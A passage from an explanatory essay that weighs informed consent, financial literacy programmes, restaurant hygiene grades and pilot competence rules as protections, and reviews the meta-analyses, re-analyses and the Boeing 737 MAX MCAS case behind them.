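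This is a good argument against treating every misunderstanding as a violation of someone's rights, but it does not show that consent keeps people safe. A patient who misunderstands a clearly explained risk may give valid consent and still suffer an injury they would not have risked had they understood.

Many participants also seem to fall short of even this lower standard. About a quarter of those in the studies that Tam and colleagues pooled did not understand that taking part was voluntary, and a similar share did not know they were in a study. Forgetting does not obviously explain this, because people questioned later did no worse on these two points. Shiely and colleagues note a debate over whether participants need to understand randomisation itself, or only that their treatment cannot be chosen to suit their needs.

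Millum and Bromwich also warn that researchers risk invalidating consent if they keep using methods they know people cannot follow when better ones are available. Emanuel and colleagues report that the average consent form requires an 11th-grade reading level, while 54% of American adults read below a sixth-grade level. Researchers who know this will find it hard to defend such forms as respecting autonomy.

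### Protections that do not depend on the participant

Medical research does not rely on consent alone. An ethics committee, called an institutional review board in the United States, normally has to approve a trial before it can recruit anyone. The committee can reject a study if the risks are too high for the likely benefits. Many large or risky trials also have a safety monitoring board, a group of independent experts who examine the results as they come in and can recommend stopping the trial if a treatment is causing harm. Both protect participants whether or not they understand concepts such as randomisation.

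These safeguards matter most when consent is impossible. *Pharmacovigilance and bioethics* explains that researchers may sometimes go ahead without consent in emergencies, or when a trial poses only minimal risk. An unconscious patient cannot understand a form, so someone else has to judge whether the risk is acceptable.

The right to withdraw from a study depends partly on understanding. Participants can leave without knowing the science or giving a reason, but they have to know that they are allowed to. About 24% of participants in the studies Tam and colleagues pooled did not know this. The problem was worse in low-income countries, where Tam and colleagues suspect that some patients fear their doctor's disapproval.

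Ethics committees review the consent form but cannot supervise the conversation with the patient, and they sometimes make the form worse. According to Emanuel and colleagues, they commonly insist on standard passages that average 463 words and are written at an 11th-grade level. A committee also cannot know whether a risk that is reasonable for most people is worth taking for a particular patient.

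Usually no ethics committee or safety monitoring board oversees an ordinary operation, so more depends on what the patient understands. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska expect surgical patients to understand no more than trial participants do, and possibly less, because researchers may explain a trial more thoroughly than doctors explain routine treatment. Their review covered only trials, so this is a guess.

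## Financial literacy programmes

Financial education, unlike a consent form, has to help with decisions that may be years away. Whether it works is in dispute. Axios' *The financial literacy industrial complex* (2021) reported that most evidence suggested it was a waste of time. GFLEC's *The Meta-Analysis of Financial Education Programs*, a summary from a research centre on financial literacy, opens with "Financial education works." Each relies on a different meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many earlier ones.

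### Two meta-analyses on one scale

In *Financial Literacy, Financial Education and Downstream Financial Behaviors*, Fernandes, Lynch and Netemeyer (2013) collected 90 tests of programmes, from newsletters to high school courses. They found that the programmes explained about 0.1% of the variance in behaviours such as saving, planning for retirement and staying out of debt. Knowing whether someone had taken a course would therefore tell you almost nothing about whether they saved. The National Endowment for Financial Education, which had little reason to want a negative result, funded the work.

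A share of variance is the square of a correlation, *r*, and a correlation converts into an effect size if about half of the people took the course:

r = √0.001 ≈ 0.03

effect size = 2r / √(1 − r²) ≈ 0.06

Kaiser, Lusardi and colleagues (2022) reached the optimistic result in *Financial education affects financial knowledge and downstream behaviors*, which pooled 76 randomised experiments with more than 160,000 participants. Their 2020 working paper reported an average effect size of 0.20 on knowledge and 0.10 on behaviour. If outcomes follow a bell curve, an effect size of 0.10 puts the average person who took a course ahead of about 54% of those who did not, compared with about 52% for an effect size of 0.06, so the two headline results are much closer than they sound.

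Kaiser and colleagues object that "variance explained" makes useful effects look trivial. Programmes that improve teaching in poorer countries have a median effect size of about 0.13, which explains less than half a percent of the variance in learning. By one estimate, an effect of that size is still worth more than half a year of ordinary schooling. The objection is sound, though a gain in test marks is easier to value than a small change in how people handle money.

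The working paper also describes its effects as at least three times as large as those in the earlier work. But that comparison uses only the 15 results that Fernandes and colleagues took from randomised trials, whose average of 0.018 was not clearly different from zero. The new estimate is only about one and a half times as large as the well-known 0.1% figure, which covers all 90 tests.

### Where the gap comes from

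Randomised trials are the most reliable evidence, so the gap between 0.018 and 0.100 needs explaining. Mistakes account for some of it. In an appendix to the working paper, Kaiser and colleagues reported that they could not reproduce the earlier figure. Fernandes and colleagues had classed three randomised experiments as non-random, and had recorded an Indian trial of rainfall insurance as showing a fall in savings. The trial had not measured savings, and Fernandes and colleagues confirmed the correction.

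The rest of the gap depends on which trials go into the average and how much weight each gets. Let σ be a trial's standard error, the typical size of its chance error. If every programme has the same true effect, as Fernandes and colleagues assumed, the best weight for a trial is 1/σ². If true effects differ between programmes, with variance τ², the best weight is 1/(σ² + τ²).

Suppose a large trial finds an effect of 0.02 with a standard error of 0.02, and a small trial finds 0.20 with a standard error of 0.10. The first formula gives the large trial 25 times the small one's weight, for an average of 0.03. If τ is 0.10, the second formula gives the large trial only about twice the small one's weight, and the average rises to 0.08.

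Kaiser and colleagues ran both versions on the early trials, with the errors corrected, and then on all the trials that measured behaviour.

| Trials included | One common effect assumed | Effects allowed to differ |
|---|---|---|
| 17 early trials, corrected | 0.036 | 0.046 |
| All 64 trials up to 2019 | 0.065 | 0.100 |

Corrections to the data and the method account for 0.018 of the 0.082 gap. The new trials and the changed assumption account for the other 0.064, but their shares depend on which change is made first. If the new trials are added first, they contribute 0.029 and the assumption contributes 0.035. If the assumption is changed first, it contributes 0.010 and the new trials contribute 0.054.

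Allowing effects to differ between programmes is clearly more realistic, because the programmes ranged from a brochure to more than 100 hours of teaching, and chance explains only about 14% of the variation in their results. But this method gives small trials more influence, which is a problem if the small trials that were published are the ones that happened to find large effects.

### What publication bias does to the estimates

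A small trial needs a large effect to reach statistical significance. If researchers and journals neglect insignificant results, the published small trials will overstate the effect of financial education. *Footprint of publication selection bias on meta-analyses* (2022) examined more than 68,000 meta-analyses in four fields and found the worst publication bias in economics. Correcting for it cut the median probability that an economic effect existed from 99.9% to 29.7%.

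In the appendix to their working paper, Kaiser and colleagues use the relationship between a trial's precision and its result to estimate what a perfectly precise trial would find. They get an effect on behaviour of 0.03 or 0.04, depending on the formula. Part of the drop from 0.10 occurs because these formulas also give large trials more weight. The seven trials big enough to detect an effect of 0.10 averaged 0.04, even when the researchers allowed effects to differ between trials.

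The published paper used another method, which the World Bank economist David McKenzie describes in *Do financial literacy interventions actually work better than I think they do*. The method estimates how much less likely statistically insignificant results are to be published, then gives more weight to those that were. The estimated effect on behaviour fell to 0.057, and the effect on knowledge to 0.15. The method assumes that small and large trials test equally effective programmes, which may be wrong because small trials can offer more personal teaching.

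| Estimate | Effect on knowledge | Effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 meta-analysis, all programmes | 0.13 (12 papers only) | 0.06 |
| 2013 meta-analysis, randomised trials | Not given | 0.02 |
| 2020 working paper, main estimate | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 2022 paper, corrected for publication bias | 0.15 | 0.06 |

The behaviour figures in the first and last rows match partly by chance, because the 2013 figure combines strong and weak studies. Still, 0.06 is a reasonable estimate of the average effect, and it is above zero.

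No later study has overturned the 2022 paper. Lorenz, Mauser and Zieser (2025), in *Is financial knowledge enough*, reviewed 68 studies from richer countries for the Austrian central bank and still treated the 2022 paper as the most recent attempt to estimate a general effect. They did not calculate a new average, and they doubt that programmes this varied support clear conclusions. They found that education consistently raised knowledge but had mixed effects on behaviour.

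### Whether the lessons last

Fernandes and colleagues found that effects on behaviour faded quickly. In their model, even 24 hours of teaching had no significant effect after about a year and a half. One hour of teaching immediately before the behaviour had as much effect as 12 hours ten months earlier. But only 29 papers reported the delay, which is very little data for a model with several interacting variables. When Kaiser and colleagues ran the same kind of model on 419 results from 52 trials, they did not find this pattern.

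They also grouped the trials by how long researchers waited to measure the outcome. The effect on behaviour was 0.099 within six months and 0.071 after six months or more. After at least two years it was 0.057, but only seven trials waited that long, and the true figure could be anywhere from almost zero to 0.11. The effect on knowledge fell further, from 0.23 to 0.14. None of the trials tested knowledge after 18 months or more, although people may need to remember a school lesson until they take out a mortgage.

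These comparisons mostly involve different programmes, so they are a poor guide to how much any one person forgets. A later Chinese trial, *Psychological mechanisms linking a financial-literacy curriculum to scenario-based financial decision quality*, followed 320 vocational students and found that their gains in knowledge had faded by six months. The trial randomised only four classes, so it adds little certainty.

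### Saving changes more than borrowing

Financial education has the largest effects on budgeting and saving, with average effect sizes of 0.15 and 0.10 in the working paper. Its effect on borrowing is the smallest, at 0.04, and is not statistically significant. Insurance and money transfers fall in between, but only six trials measured each. After correction for publication bias, the effects on budgeting and saving fall to 0.05 and 0.06, and the effect on borrowing drops slightly below zero. GFLEC nevertheless lists credit alongside budgeting and saving as an area of particular improvement.

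Even the better results need some caution. The appendix counts a positive attitude towards budgeting as good budgeting behaviour, alongside a written budget. Few trials checked people's answers against bank or credit records, and people who have just spent seven hours on a course, the median length, know which answers are expected. McKenzie adds that whether saving more or borrowing less is an improvement depends on what a person wants and what else they could do with the money.

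The best evidence that education can improve borrowing comes from outside the trials. Some American states require high school students to study personal finance before they graduate. Researchers have measured the effects by difference-in-differences, as in the credit card study, using students in other states as the comparison group. Kaiser and colleagues cite studies in which these requirements raised credit scores, reduced defaults and moved student borrowing towards cheaper loans. An analysis of mandates from 1957 to 1982 found no effect on investment or credit management. Under those older mandates, schools often did not have to offer a course and instead brought in someone from a bank to give a single lecture.

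The recent state results deserve weight because they concern real legal requirements and cover longer periods than most trials. Their findings on borrowing conflict with those of the trials, and nobody has established why. Timing may be the reason, because many of these students were about to take out their first loans.

Education may also have looked more promising than it was because people who know more about money tend to manage it better. Fernandes and colleagues found a correlation of 0.13 between scores on financial literacy tests and financial behaviour, about four times the correlation for taking a course. They then surveyed 543 American adults and found that financial knowledge predicted all five behaviours they asked about, including having an emergency fund and avoiding bank fees. After they accounted for traits such as confidence and a habit of planning, knowledge clearly predicted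 only one of the five. A course that teaches facts may not change those traits.

### Timing, intensity and cost

Longer programmes seem to have larger effects. *Does Financial Education Impact Financial Literacy and Financial Behavior* (Kaiser and Menkhoff, 2017) pooled 126 studies and found that intensity mattered, with tentative evidence that compulsory education was less effective. Lorenz and colleagues report that in the 2022 meta-analysis, personal counselling had the largest effects and brief informational nudges had smaller ones. The gap between effects on knowledge and effects on behaviour is especially wide in schools. *Financial education in schools* (Kaiser and Menkhoff) found an average effect of 0.33 on knowledge and 0.07 on behaviour.

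Fernandes and colleagues recommend "just in time" education, tied to a decision people are about to make. McKenzie's experience supports this. Of the several programmes he has evaluated, the only one that really succeeded trained Indonesian migrants and their families just before the migrants left for much better-paid jobs abroad. The payday lender's envelope was similarly timed, reaching borrowers as they collected their cash.

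Voluntary courses also attract few people. McKenzie's team sent 40,000 letters inviting people to a course in Mexico City and got 42 responses. In another Mexican trial, only 0.8% of the credit card customers offered training attended.

The programmes are fairly cheap, at least where anyone has published the price. Twenty papers reported costs, with a median of about $23 per person and a mean of about $60. McKenzie used data from a trial in the Philippines to work out what an effect of 0.057 buys. Savings there had a standard deviation of about $164:

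0.057 × $164 ≈ $9

Spending $23 to get someone to save $9 more looks like poor value. The calculation is rough, because a saving habit could last for years and other programmes cost less. A course in Peruvian schools cost $4.80 per pupil and also improved the teachers' credit scores. The cheapest programmes could therefore pass a cost test that a typical one would fail.

### Willis's case against financial education

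Willis, who called disclosure a fig leaf, has also argued that education serves as a substitute for regulation. Willis argues partly that firms invent new products faster than anyone can teach people to understand them. In Money Magazine's *Why you can't teach money* (2008), Willis said that educators cannot match the billions that sellers of financial products spend. In *Against Financial Literacy Education*, Willis notes that people do not usually act as their own doctors or lawyers, and asks why they should be their own financial experts.

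The other part of the argument is political. If the official remedy for a bad loan is education, a borrower in trouble seems to have failed to learn, and the pressure to regulate the lender weakens. In 2008, during the mortgage crisis, Congress set aside money to teach borrowers about home loans. Willis finds the credit industry's support for financial education suspicious, since the industry would lose money if the education worked. Some of the best-known financial education materials for American schools come from financial firms, including the bank Wells Fargo.

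Willis would object even to financial education that worked, because making it work would take enormous amounts of time and money and intrude on people's privacy. Customers don't have to give up time, money or privacy to be protected by a limit on credit card fees.

Defenders can answer the first part fairly well, because the basic principles of personal finance hardly change even though products do. Lorenz and colleagues point out that a book from 1926 already covered controlling spending, compound interest and the risks of investing. This may also explain why education improves people's saving more than their borrowing. A saver can rely largely on these principles, while a borrower has to judge a particular contract that a lender designed. No trial has tested this explanation.

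The reply to the argument about blame is weaker. In *Financial Literacy Education Under Attack* (2008), a provider of financial education agreed with Willis that education should not replace meaningful reform. Governments can teach people and regulate lenders at the same time. But experiments on students cannot show whether education makes governments less likely to regulate, because that is a question about politics.

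The newer evidence supports the defenders of financial education on fairness. In the larger set of trials, the effect on behaviour was 0.099 for people with low incomes and 0.104 for everyone else, a difference that chance could easily produce. Fernandes and colleagues had earlier found weaker effects among people with low incomes.

### Does education rarely improve decisions?

The claim that financial education "rarely improves decisions" is fair when applied to individuals. McKenzie calculates that if 20% of people have a bank account, an effect of 0.057 raises the share by 2.2 percentage points. The course therefore made no net difference to whether about 98 in every 100 people had an account.

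Financial literacy programmes usually improve saving and budgeting decisions a little. The average improvement in behaviour remains after every correction for publication bias, and a cheap course just before a big decision can be worth its cost. For borrowing, the trials still suggest that programmes usually don't improve decisions, and the results from American high schools are the main reason to doubt this.

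## Restaurant hygiene grades

A diner in Los Angeles who wants to avoid a dirty kitchen only has to read one letter in the restaurant's window, while a student on a personal finance course may have to remember the lesson for years. These hygiene grades are the standard example of a disclosure that works. Ho notes in *Fudging the Nudge* (2012) that even Ben-Shahar and Schneider treated them as an exception in the article where they declared mandated disclosure a failure.

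### What happened in Los Angeles

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens on three consecutive evenings. A month later, the county's supervisors voted unanimously to make restaurants display hygiene grades, and the rule took effect in January 1998. Inspectors already visited each restaurant about twice a year, but until then owners did not have to show diners the results.

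Inspectors started from 100 points and took off a fixed number for each violation, such as five for food at the wrong temperature and three for signs of cockroaches. A score of 90 or more earned an A, the 80s a B and the 70s a C. For scores below 70, the card showed the number instead of a letter. Each of the county's 88 cities could decide whether to adopt the rule. In cities that had not, restaurants still received a card but did not have to display it. The cards remain in use, although LAist's *LA County health grade colors have changed* reports that the A has changed from blue to green.

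*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) studied the change using inspection results, restaurant revenue from tax records, and hospital admissions. Where display was compulsory, hygiene scores rose by 4.4 points (5.3%), an effect size of about 0.4. Every restaurant got a card at its next inspection, so this estimate comes mainly from comparing scores before and after the cards were introduced.

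The revenue results had a better comparison group, because inspectors came at random times and some restaurants were still waiting for their first grade card. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not change when its hygiene did. With compulsory cards, revenue rose by 5.7% at A restaurants and 0.7% at B restaurants, and fell by about 1% at C restaurants. Diners evidently noticed the letters and acted on them, but few borrowers did the same with the payoff notice on their credit card statements.

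The most famous result concerned health. Jin and Leslie estimated that compulsory grades cut hospital admissions for food-borne illness by 20%.

### The salmonella outbreak

Nearly 30 places around the world have adopted restaurant grades since that study appeared. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) found that officials or commentators cited the illness result in 61% of the debates that preceded such decisions, although no one had re-examined it.

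The three researchers were originally planning a randomised trial of grades in and around Seattle, and wanted to use hospital admissions as the outcome. But admissions varied so much by chance that even a 20% fall would have been hard to detect. To find out why Los Angeles had been different, they extended the hospital records from five years to 26. They also collected the reports of food-borne illness that doctors and laboratories must send to the authorities. These reports are far more numerous than admissions. In the late 1990s, Los Angeles averaged 1,701 reported cases of salmonella a year, compared with 213 hospital admissions.

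The longer records show a salmonella outbreak in southern California, one of the largest in the state's history, that peaked around 1994, just before Jin and Leslie's hospital data began. The main source appears to have been contaminated eggs from one large ranch. Egg producers responded with testing, vaccination and stricter safety rules, and salmonella declined across the region. In 1998, the year Los Angeles introduced its grades, reported salmonella fell by 20% there and by 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which had no restaurant grades.

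Ho and colleagues then ran a placebo test. They applied Jin and Leslie's statistical model to the other counties of Southern California, as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998. None had, but the estimated "effect" was practically the same as in Los Angeles.

They also found a flaw in the model. Jin and Leslie had used other digestive disorders, such as ulcers, as a second comparison, since cleaner restaurants should not affect them. This calls for a difference-in-differences estimate for each kind of illness, with one subtracted from the other:

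effect = (food-borne change in LA − food-borne change elsewhere) − (digestive change in LA − digestive change elsewhere)

The original model let the two kinds of illness follow separate trends in Los Angeles but fitted a single trend to both everywhere else. This matters because food-borne admissions were falling while other digestive admissions were rising. With the rest of Southern California as the comparison, and changes on a logarithmic scale where −0.19 is a fall of about 17%, the two versions give:

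Separate trends: (−0.19 − (−0.19)) − (0.08 − 0.09) = 0.01

One shared trend elsewhere: (−0.20 − (−0.05)) − (0.09 − (−0.05)) = −0.29

The −0.05 in the second line is the average of a steep fall and a rise, and describes neither illness. Almost all of the apparent effect comes from using it twice. (Ho and colleagues report 0.02 and −0.28, since they rounded only at the end.)

How much of the original result survives the correction depends on the comparison group and on which illnesses count as food-borne. These are the estimated effects of compulsory grades on food-borne admissions, using data from 1995 to 1999:

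| Comparison group | Illnesses counted | Original model | Corrected model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest of California | Jin and Leslie's list | 27% fall | 18% fall |
| Rest of California | Same list plus campylobacter | 26% fall | 10% fall, not significant |
| Rest of Southern California | Jin and Leslie's list | 27% fall | No change |

The original model gives 27% here instead of 20% because the researchers grouped the data slightly differently. The 18% in the first row is statistically significant, but its comparison group includes Northern California, which escaped the outbreak. Including campylobacter, another leading cause of food poisoning, gives salmonella less weight. The effect disappears in the most convincing comparison, which is with Southern California.

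The grades may still have improved health, because the last estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall of 10% or even 15%.

In a reply published under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) agreed that admissions did not fall significantly more in Los Angeles than in the rest of Southern California, but suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in the neighbouring counties too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, found this implausible because the region covers more than 55,000 square miles and inspectors needed months to visit the 20,000 or more restaurants in Los Angeles alone. Any benefit that spread outwards should have appeared first and most strongly in Los Angeles, but the model estimated an equal fall across the region within the first three months. When they added data from 1993 and 1994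 to the corrected model, they found no significant effect relative to any comparison group.

The outbreak is a much better explanation. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the results on scores and revenue, and they offer no evidence against them. So diners responded to the grades and restaurants got higher scores, but nobody has shown that fewer people fell ill.

### Diners who choose and restaurants that clean up

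In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil argue that disclosure works only if the information becomes part of the routines of both the people who read it and the organisations it describes. Diners need it where they choose a restaurant, in a form they can take in at once. Owners have to notice that customers care about the grade and make hygiene part of how they run the business. According to Ho, Fung, Graham and Weil rated restaurant grades as one of only two "highly effective" disclosure schemes, partly because diners and health officials want the same thing.

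The theory's evidence on restaurants came entirely from Los Angeles, so its best example is weaker than it looked in 2007. The theory still fits the revenue results and the payday loan experiment.

The theory also implies that a grade can protect people in two ways. Diners can switch from dirty restaurants to clean ones, which helps only those who switch. Owners can also clean their kitchens because they expect customers to judge them, which helps everyone who eats there. Craswell's dynamic disclosure works in the second way.

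Jin and Leslie found signs of both. The revenue figures show that diners chose differently, and the rise in scores suggests that owners made changes. The rise was just as large when the researchers left out restaurants that seemed to have closed, so it did not come from the dirtiest ones going out of business. Scores also rose by 3.25 points in cities where owners could hide the card, although those owners may have expected that they would soon have to display it.

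*Digitizing Disclosure* describes a later test of both effects, run with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco. Showing hygiene scores on Yelp reduced customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% compared with higher-scoring ones. A prominent alert on the worst restaurants' pages reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%. Restaurants that received an alert were then less likely to get a second one, which suggests that their owners had improved hygiene. But a second alert depends on an inspector, so lenient inspections could explain part of this result.

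Owners may improve hygiene even if few customers read the grades. Suppose one customer in 20 refuses to eat at a restaurant with a B, and the other 19 never look at the grade. The restaurant loses 5% of its revenue, about the gap that Jin and Leslie found between an A and a B. For an average Los Angeles restaurant at the time, that was $13,000 a year. An owner who can fix the kitchen for less will do so, and the other 19 customers will get safer food too. The owner can't easily treat careful customers differently, as a lender can by waiving their fees, because everyone's food comes from the same kitchen.

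Grades still work only if enough customers care about them. If only one or two in every 1,000 cared, as with the software licences, the B would cost the restaurant at most about $500 a year, and the owner might well ignore it.

### Who grades the graders?

A restaurant owner can get an A by cleaning the kitchen or by getting a more lenient inspector. If the lenient inspector costs less than cleaning, the grade improves without the food becoming safer. Diners can't tell the difference, just as most readers of a published AI audit or safety report can't examine the system themselves.

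Jin and Leslie saw signs of lenient grading from the start. Scores had been spread smoothly before the grade cards were introduced, but afterwards a large number of restaurants scored exactly 90, the lowest possible A. Jin and Leslie thought inspectors were most likely overlooking a violation to spare a restaurant a B. Leniency therefore probably explains some of the 4.4-point rise in scores.

In *Fudging the Nudge*, Ho examined more than 700,000 inspections in ten other places. San Diego has graded restaurants since 1947. In 2011, 703 of its restaurants had a score of 90 and only two had a score of 89. Of the 8,941 graded restaurants, eight had a B and none had a C, so diners learned almost nothing from an A. Louisville lowered its threshold for an A from 93 to 90 and then to 85.

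In New York, which began grading in 2010, grades varied widely, but a restaurant's score one year predicted little about its cleanliness the next. Ho attributes much of this to a scoring scheme too complicated for inspectors to apply consistently. It had 1,286 possible penalty points, compared with 100 in San Diego. Inspectors also spent time returning to fairly safe restaurants to settle their grades, which left less time for the most dangerous ones. Ho found no discernible fall in food-borne illness, but this is weak evidence because the later work showed that such a fall is hard to detect.

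Letter grades invite leniency because a single point can change a restaurant's grade. Diners see the same grade for scores of 91 and 99, but different grades for 89 and 90. Makofske (2017), in *Mandatory Disclosure, Letter-Grade Systems, and Corruption*, concludes that this system gives restaurants fairly weak reasons to improve their hygiene at the threshold and fairly strong reasons to manipulate a score just below it.

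Los Angeles has tried to tighten its grading. Under the Los Angeles County Department of Public Health's *Changes to the Retail Food Facility Grading System* (2016), inspectors deduct three extra points when they find two or more major violations. For some violations, they can deduct either two points or four, depending on severity, and only four-point violations count towards the extra penalty. Makofske found in *Making the Violation Fit the Punishment?* (2025) that inspectors became 46% more likely to choose the smaller deduction where the new rule put a letter grade at stake.

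Even an honest inspector can grade only what is on the list. In an article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005), Leslie warned that if health insurers received similar report cards, they might work towards the best grade even where the criteria were wrong for them. The Transparency Policy Project reports a related complaint from critics of restaurant grading, who say the rules conflict with how some ethnic cuisines normally prepare food.

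Replacing the lenient inspectors might not help either. Makofske found that some inspectors ignored whether a letter grade was at stake but often chose the smaller deduction anyway. The inspectors who did the most to protect A grades seemed stricter than their colleagues the rest of the time, and may be more reliable overall.

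## Airline pilots and new drivers: duties to be competent

A hygiene grade works only if enough diners read it. Airline passengers don't have to read or understand anything, because the law requires pilots to show that they can fly the aircraft, and to keep showing it for as long as they work.

Flying has become much safer under this system. *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity*, a study of trainee pilots, reports that fatal accidents fell from 40 per million flights in 1959 to 0.14 in recent years, and attributes a significant share of the fall to training. Engines, navigation and weather forecasting also improved over those decades, so we cannot tell from these figures how much of the fall came from training.

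### What a pilot has to prove

The strongest argument for competence duties is that they address the steps at which disclosures fail. A disclosure has to work for whoever receives it, but an airline can choose its pilots. US airline pilots normally need 1,500 hours of flying experience and have to pass regular medical examinations.

Pilots also have to demonstrate their skill. To fly a large jet, they need a type rating, which covers one model or a family of similar models. They earn it by flying set manoeuvres in front of an examiner, usually in a simulator. An instructor can simulate an engine failure during take-off, watch how the pilot responds, explain any mistakes and run the take-off again. Unlike a comprehension test, a simulator check measures the behaviour the rule is meant to produce.

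Airline captains must keep passing tests throughout their careers. Under the standard US rules, they return to the simulator about every six months, and at least one visit a year is a formal check. A captain who fails may not fly passengers until he or she passes.

Pilots can also act on what they know, unlike Chris Consumer, whose car was already at the repair shop. US regulations give the captain final authority over the aircraft and let the captain break the flying rules as far as an emergency requires. The EU's AI Act likewise requires people who oversee high-risk AI systems to have authority as well as competence and training.

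Training can raise every fraction in the chain from notice to action. In the invented example of the loan notice, only 3% of borrowers acted. If 99% of pilots got through each of four steps, about 96% would respond correctly:

0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.96

Even that would be far too low for an airliner, which is one reason it has two pilots and several backup systems. The method is also expensive. It suits a job that relatively few people do every week, but no government could give every borrower comparable training twice a year.

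### Emergencies that pilots have not rehearsed

In 2013, the NASA psychologist Steve Casner and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, published a test of how well this training carries over to real emergencies. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, reports that 18 working Boeing 747 pilots flew a realistic simulator and all responded correctly to emergencies in the form they had practised. They often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies arose in unfamiliar circumstances.

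The emergencies were a stall (in which the wings lose lift), a sudden change of wind near the ground, and an engine failure on take-off. According to *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle, and surprise effects in the aviation context*, surprised pilots took longer to respond and carried out the procedures less accurately.

The pilots knew the procedures, since they had just used them. They had more trouble recognising which emergency they were in, a skill that Geven thinks pilots have to learn separately. Pilots know roughly what is coming in a routine check, so the check can overstate how well they would handle an emergency on an ordinary flight. Tests of mortgage forms have a similar weakness.

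Fright makes recognition harder. According to a study hosted by EASA, the European aviation regulator, startled pilots may drop well-learned procedures and do the first thing that comes to mind. In a more recent simulator experiment, *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, pilots who were more startled processed information more slowly.

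Better training seems to help. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a study by Gillen in which crews with training aimed at the startle response did equally well in two different emergencies. Gillen wanted further research on how long the benefit lasts. Casner advised varying the drills and sometimes taking pilots by surprise. So the 2013 result counts against predictable training, but it doesn't show that pilots can't learn to handle surprises.

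### Skills that last and skills that fade

Another problem is that pilots who supervise an autopilot get less practice at flying. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working 747 pilots with various automatic systems switched off. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours.

The pilots' physical skills had lasted well. When they flew arrivals without the autopilot or the flight director, a display that shows which way to steer, they went off course once in 48 opportunities, although only two of the 16 said they practised this kind of flying at least sometimes. They missed more of their assigned speeds and altitudes than with the autopilot on, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

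Their mental skills were worse. When the pilots had to navigate without the computer that normally tracks the route, only one of the 16 got through an arrival, an approach and an abandoned landing without a significant error. Three went below the minimum safe altitude for the approach. Four read an altitude aloud from the chart and then failed to descend to it.

The researchers also introduced three instrument faults, having secretly disabled the system that would normally warn of them.

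| Fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagged behind | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% strayed from their altitude |
| Heading indicator was skewed | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% strayed from their heading |
| All airspeed readings were false | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% triggered the stall warning |

Almost all the pilots noticed each fault, but they lost time and altitude working out what the odd reading meant and what to do about it. All five who didn't check the other altimeters strayed from their altitude, but so did seven of the 11 who did check them. When the airspeed reading was false, half of the pilots set off the stall warning no more than twice before they sorted out the problem, and the other half set it off between four and 13 times.

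Seven pilots said that their airline's refresher training at least sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings, but they handled the three faults no better than the other pilots. Casner and colleagues suspect that airlines rehearse a few familiar failures, which would fit the 2013 result.

Daydreaming may be part of the explanation. An experimenter asked the pilots about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. They were daydreaming 20% of the time with the navigation computer on and 5% with it off. Pilots who daydreamed more made more navigation errors. The correlation was 0.56, so daydreaming accounted for about 30% of the variation in errors. The researchers infer that pilots keep their mental skills if they follow what the automation is doing and lose them if they don't.

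This inference goes a little further than the data. The researchers had no earlier results for these 16 pilots, so they could not measure whether any of them had declined, and weaker pilots may simply daydream more. The test conditions were also harsher than a real flight, since the copilot had instructions not to point out problems or suggest solutions. The inference does agree with a 1971 experiment in which trained pilots stopped flying for four months. They kept their hand-eye skills, but their memory for procedures and ability to recognise abnormal situations deteriorated significantly.

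### A flight-control system missing from the manual

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes show what can happen when a manufacturer relies on pilots' competence without giving them what they need to use it. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing all 157.

The MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and tended to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose back down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail. MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, MCAS still pushed the nose down. The pilots could counter it with switches on the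 control wheel, but it pushed again five seconds after they let go.

Most pilots did not know that MCAS existed. According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing managers approved a change in March 2016 that made MCAS more powerful at low speeds. Within hours, Boeing asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The FAA officials who agreed had not heard about the change. The staff could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the change and the request.

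Boeing had a large financial reason to keep training short. If the FAA had required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737, Boeing would have owed Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each MAX. Southwest had ordered 200 and had an option on 191 more, so the discounts could have totalled nearly $400 million. The programme's chief engineer told the committee that avoiding simulator training was a "design objective". As early as 2013, Boeing employees had planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might lead to more training.

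Even competent pilots depend on others to tell them what the aircraft does. Both pilots on the Lion Air flight had more than 4,000 hours on 737s and had passed the usual checks, but none of that experience covered MCAS. The alert meant to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on more than 80% of MAX aircraft. Boeing had known this since 2017, but the manual it later gave Lion Air described the alert as if it worked.

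### How quickly Boeing expected pilots to react

Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would immediately recognise a false MCAS activation and follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes using two switches to cut off the stabiliser's electric motor. Boeing therefore rated the hazard as "major", two levels below "catastrophic".

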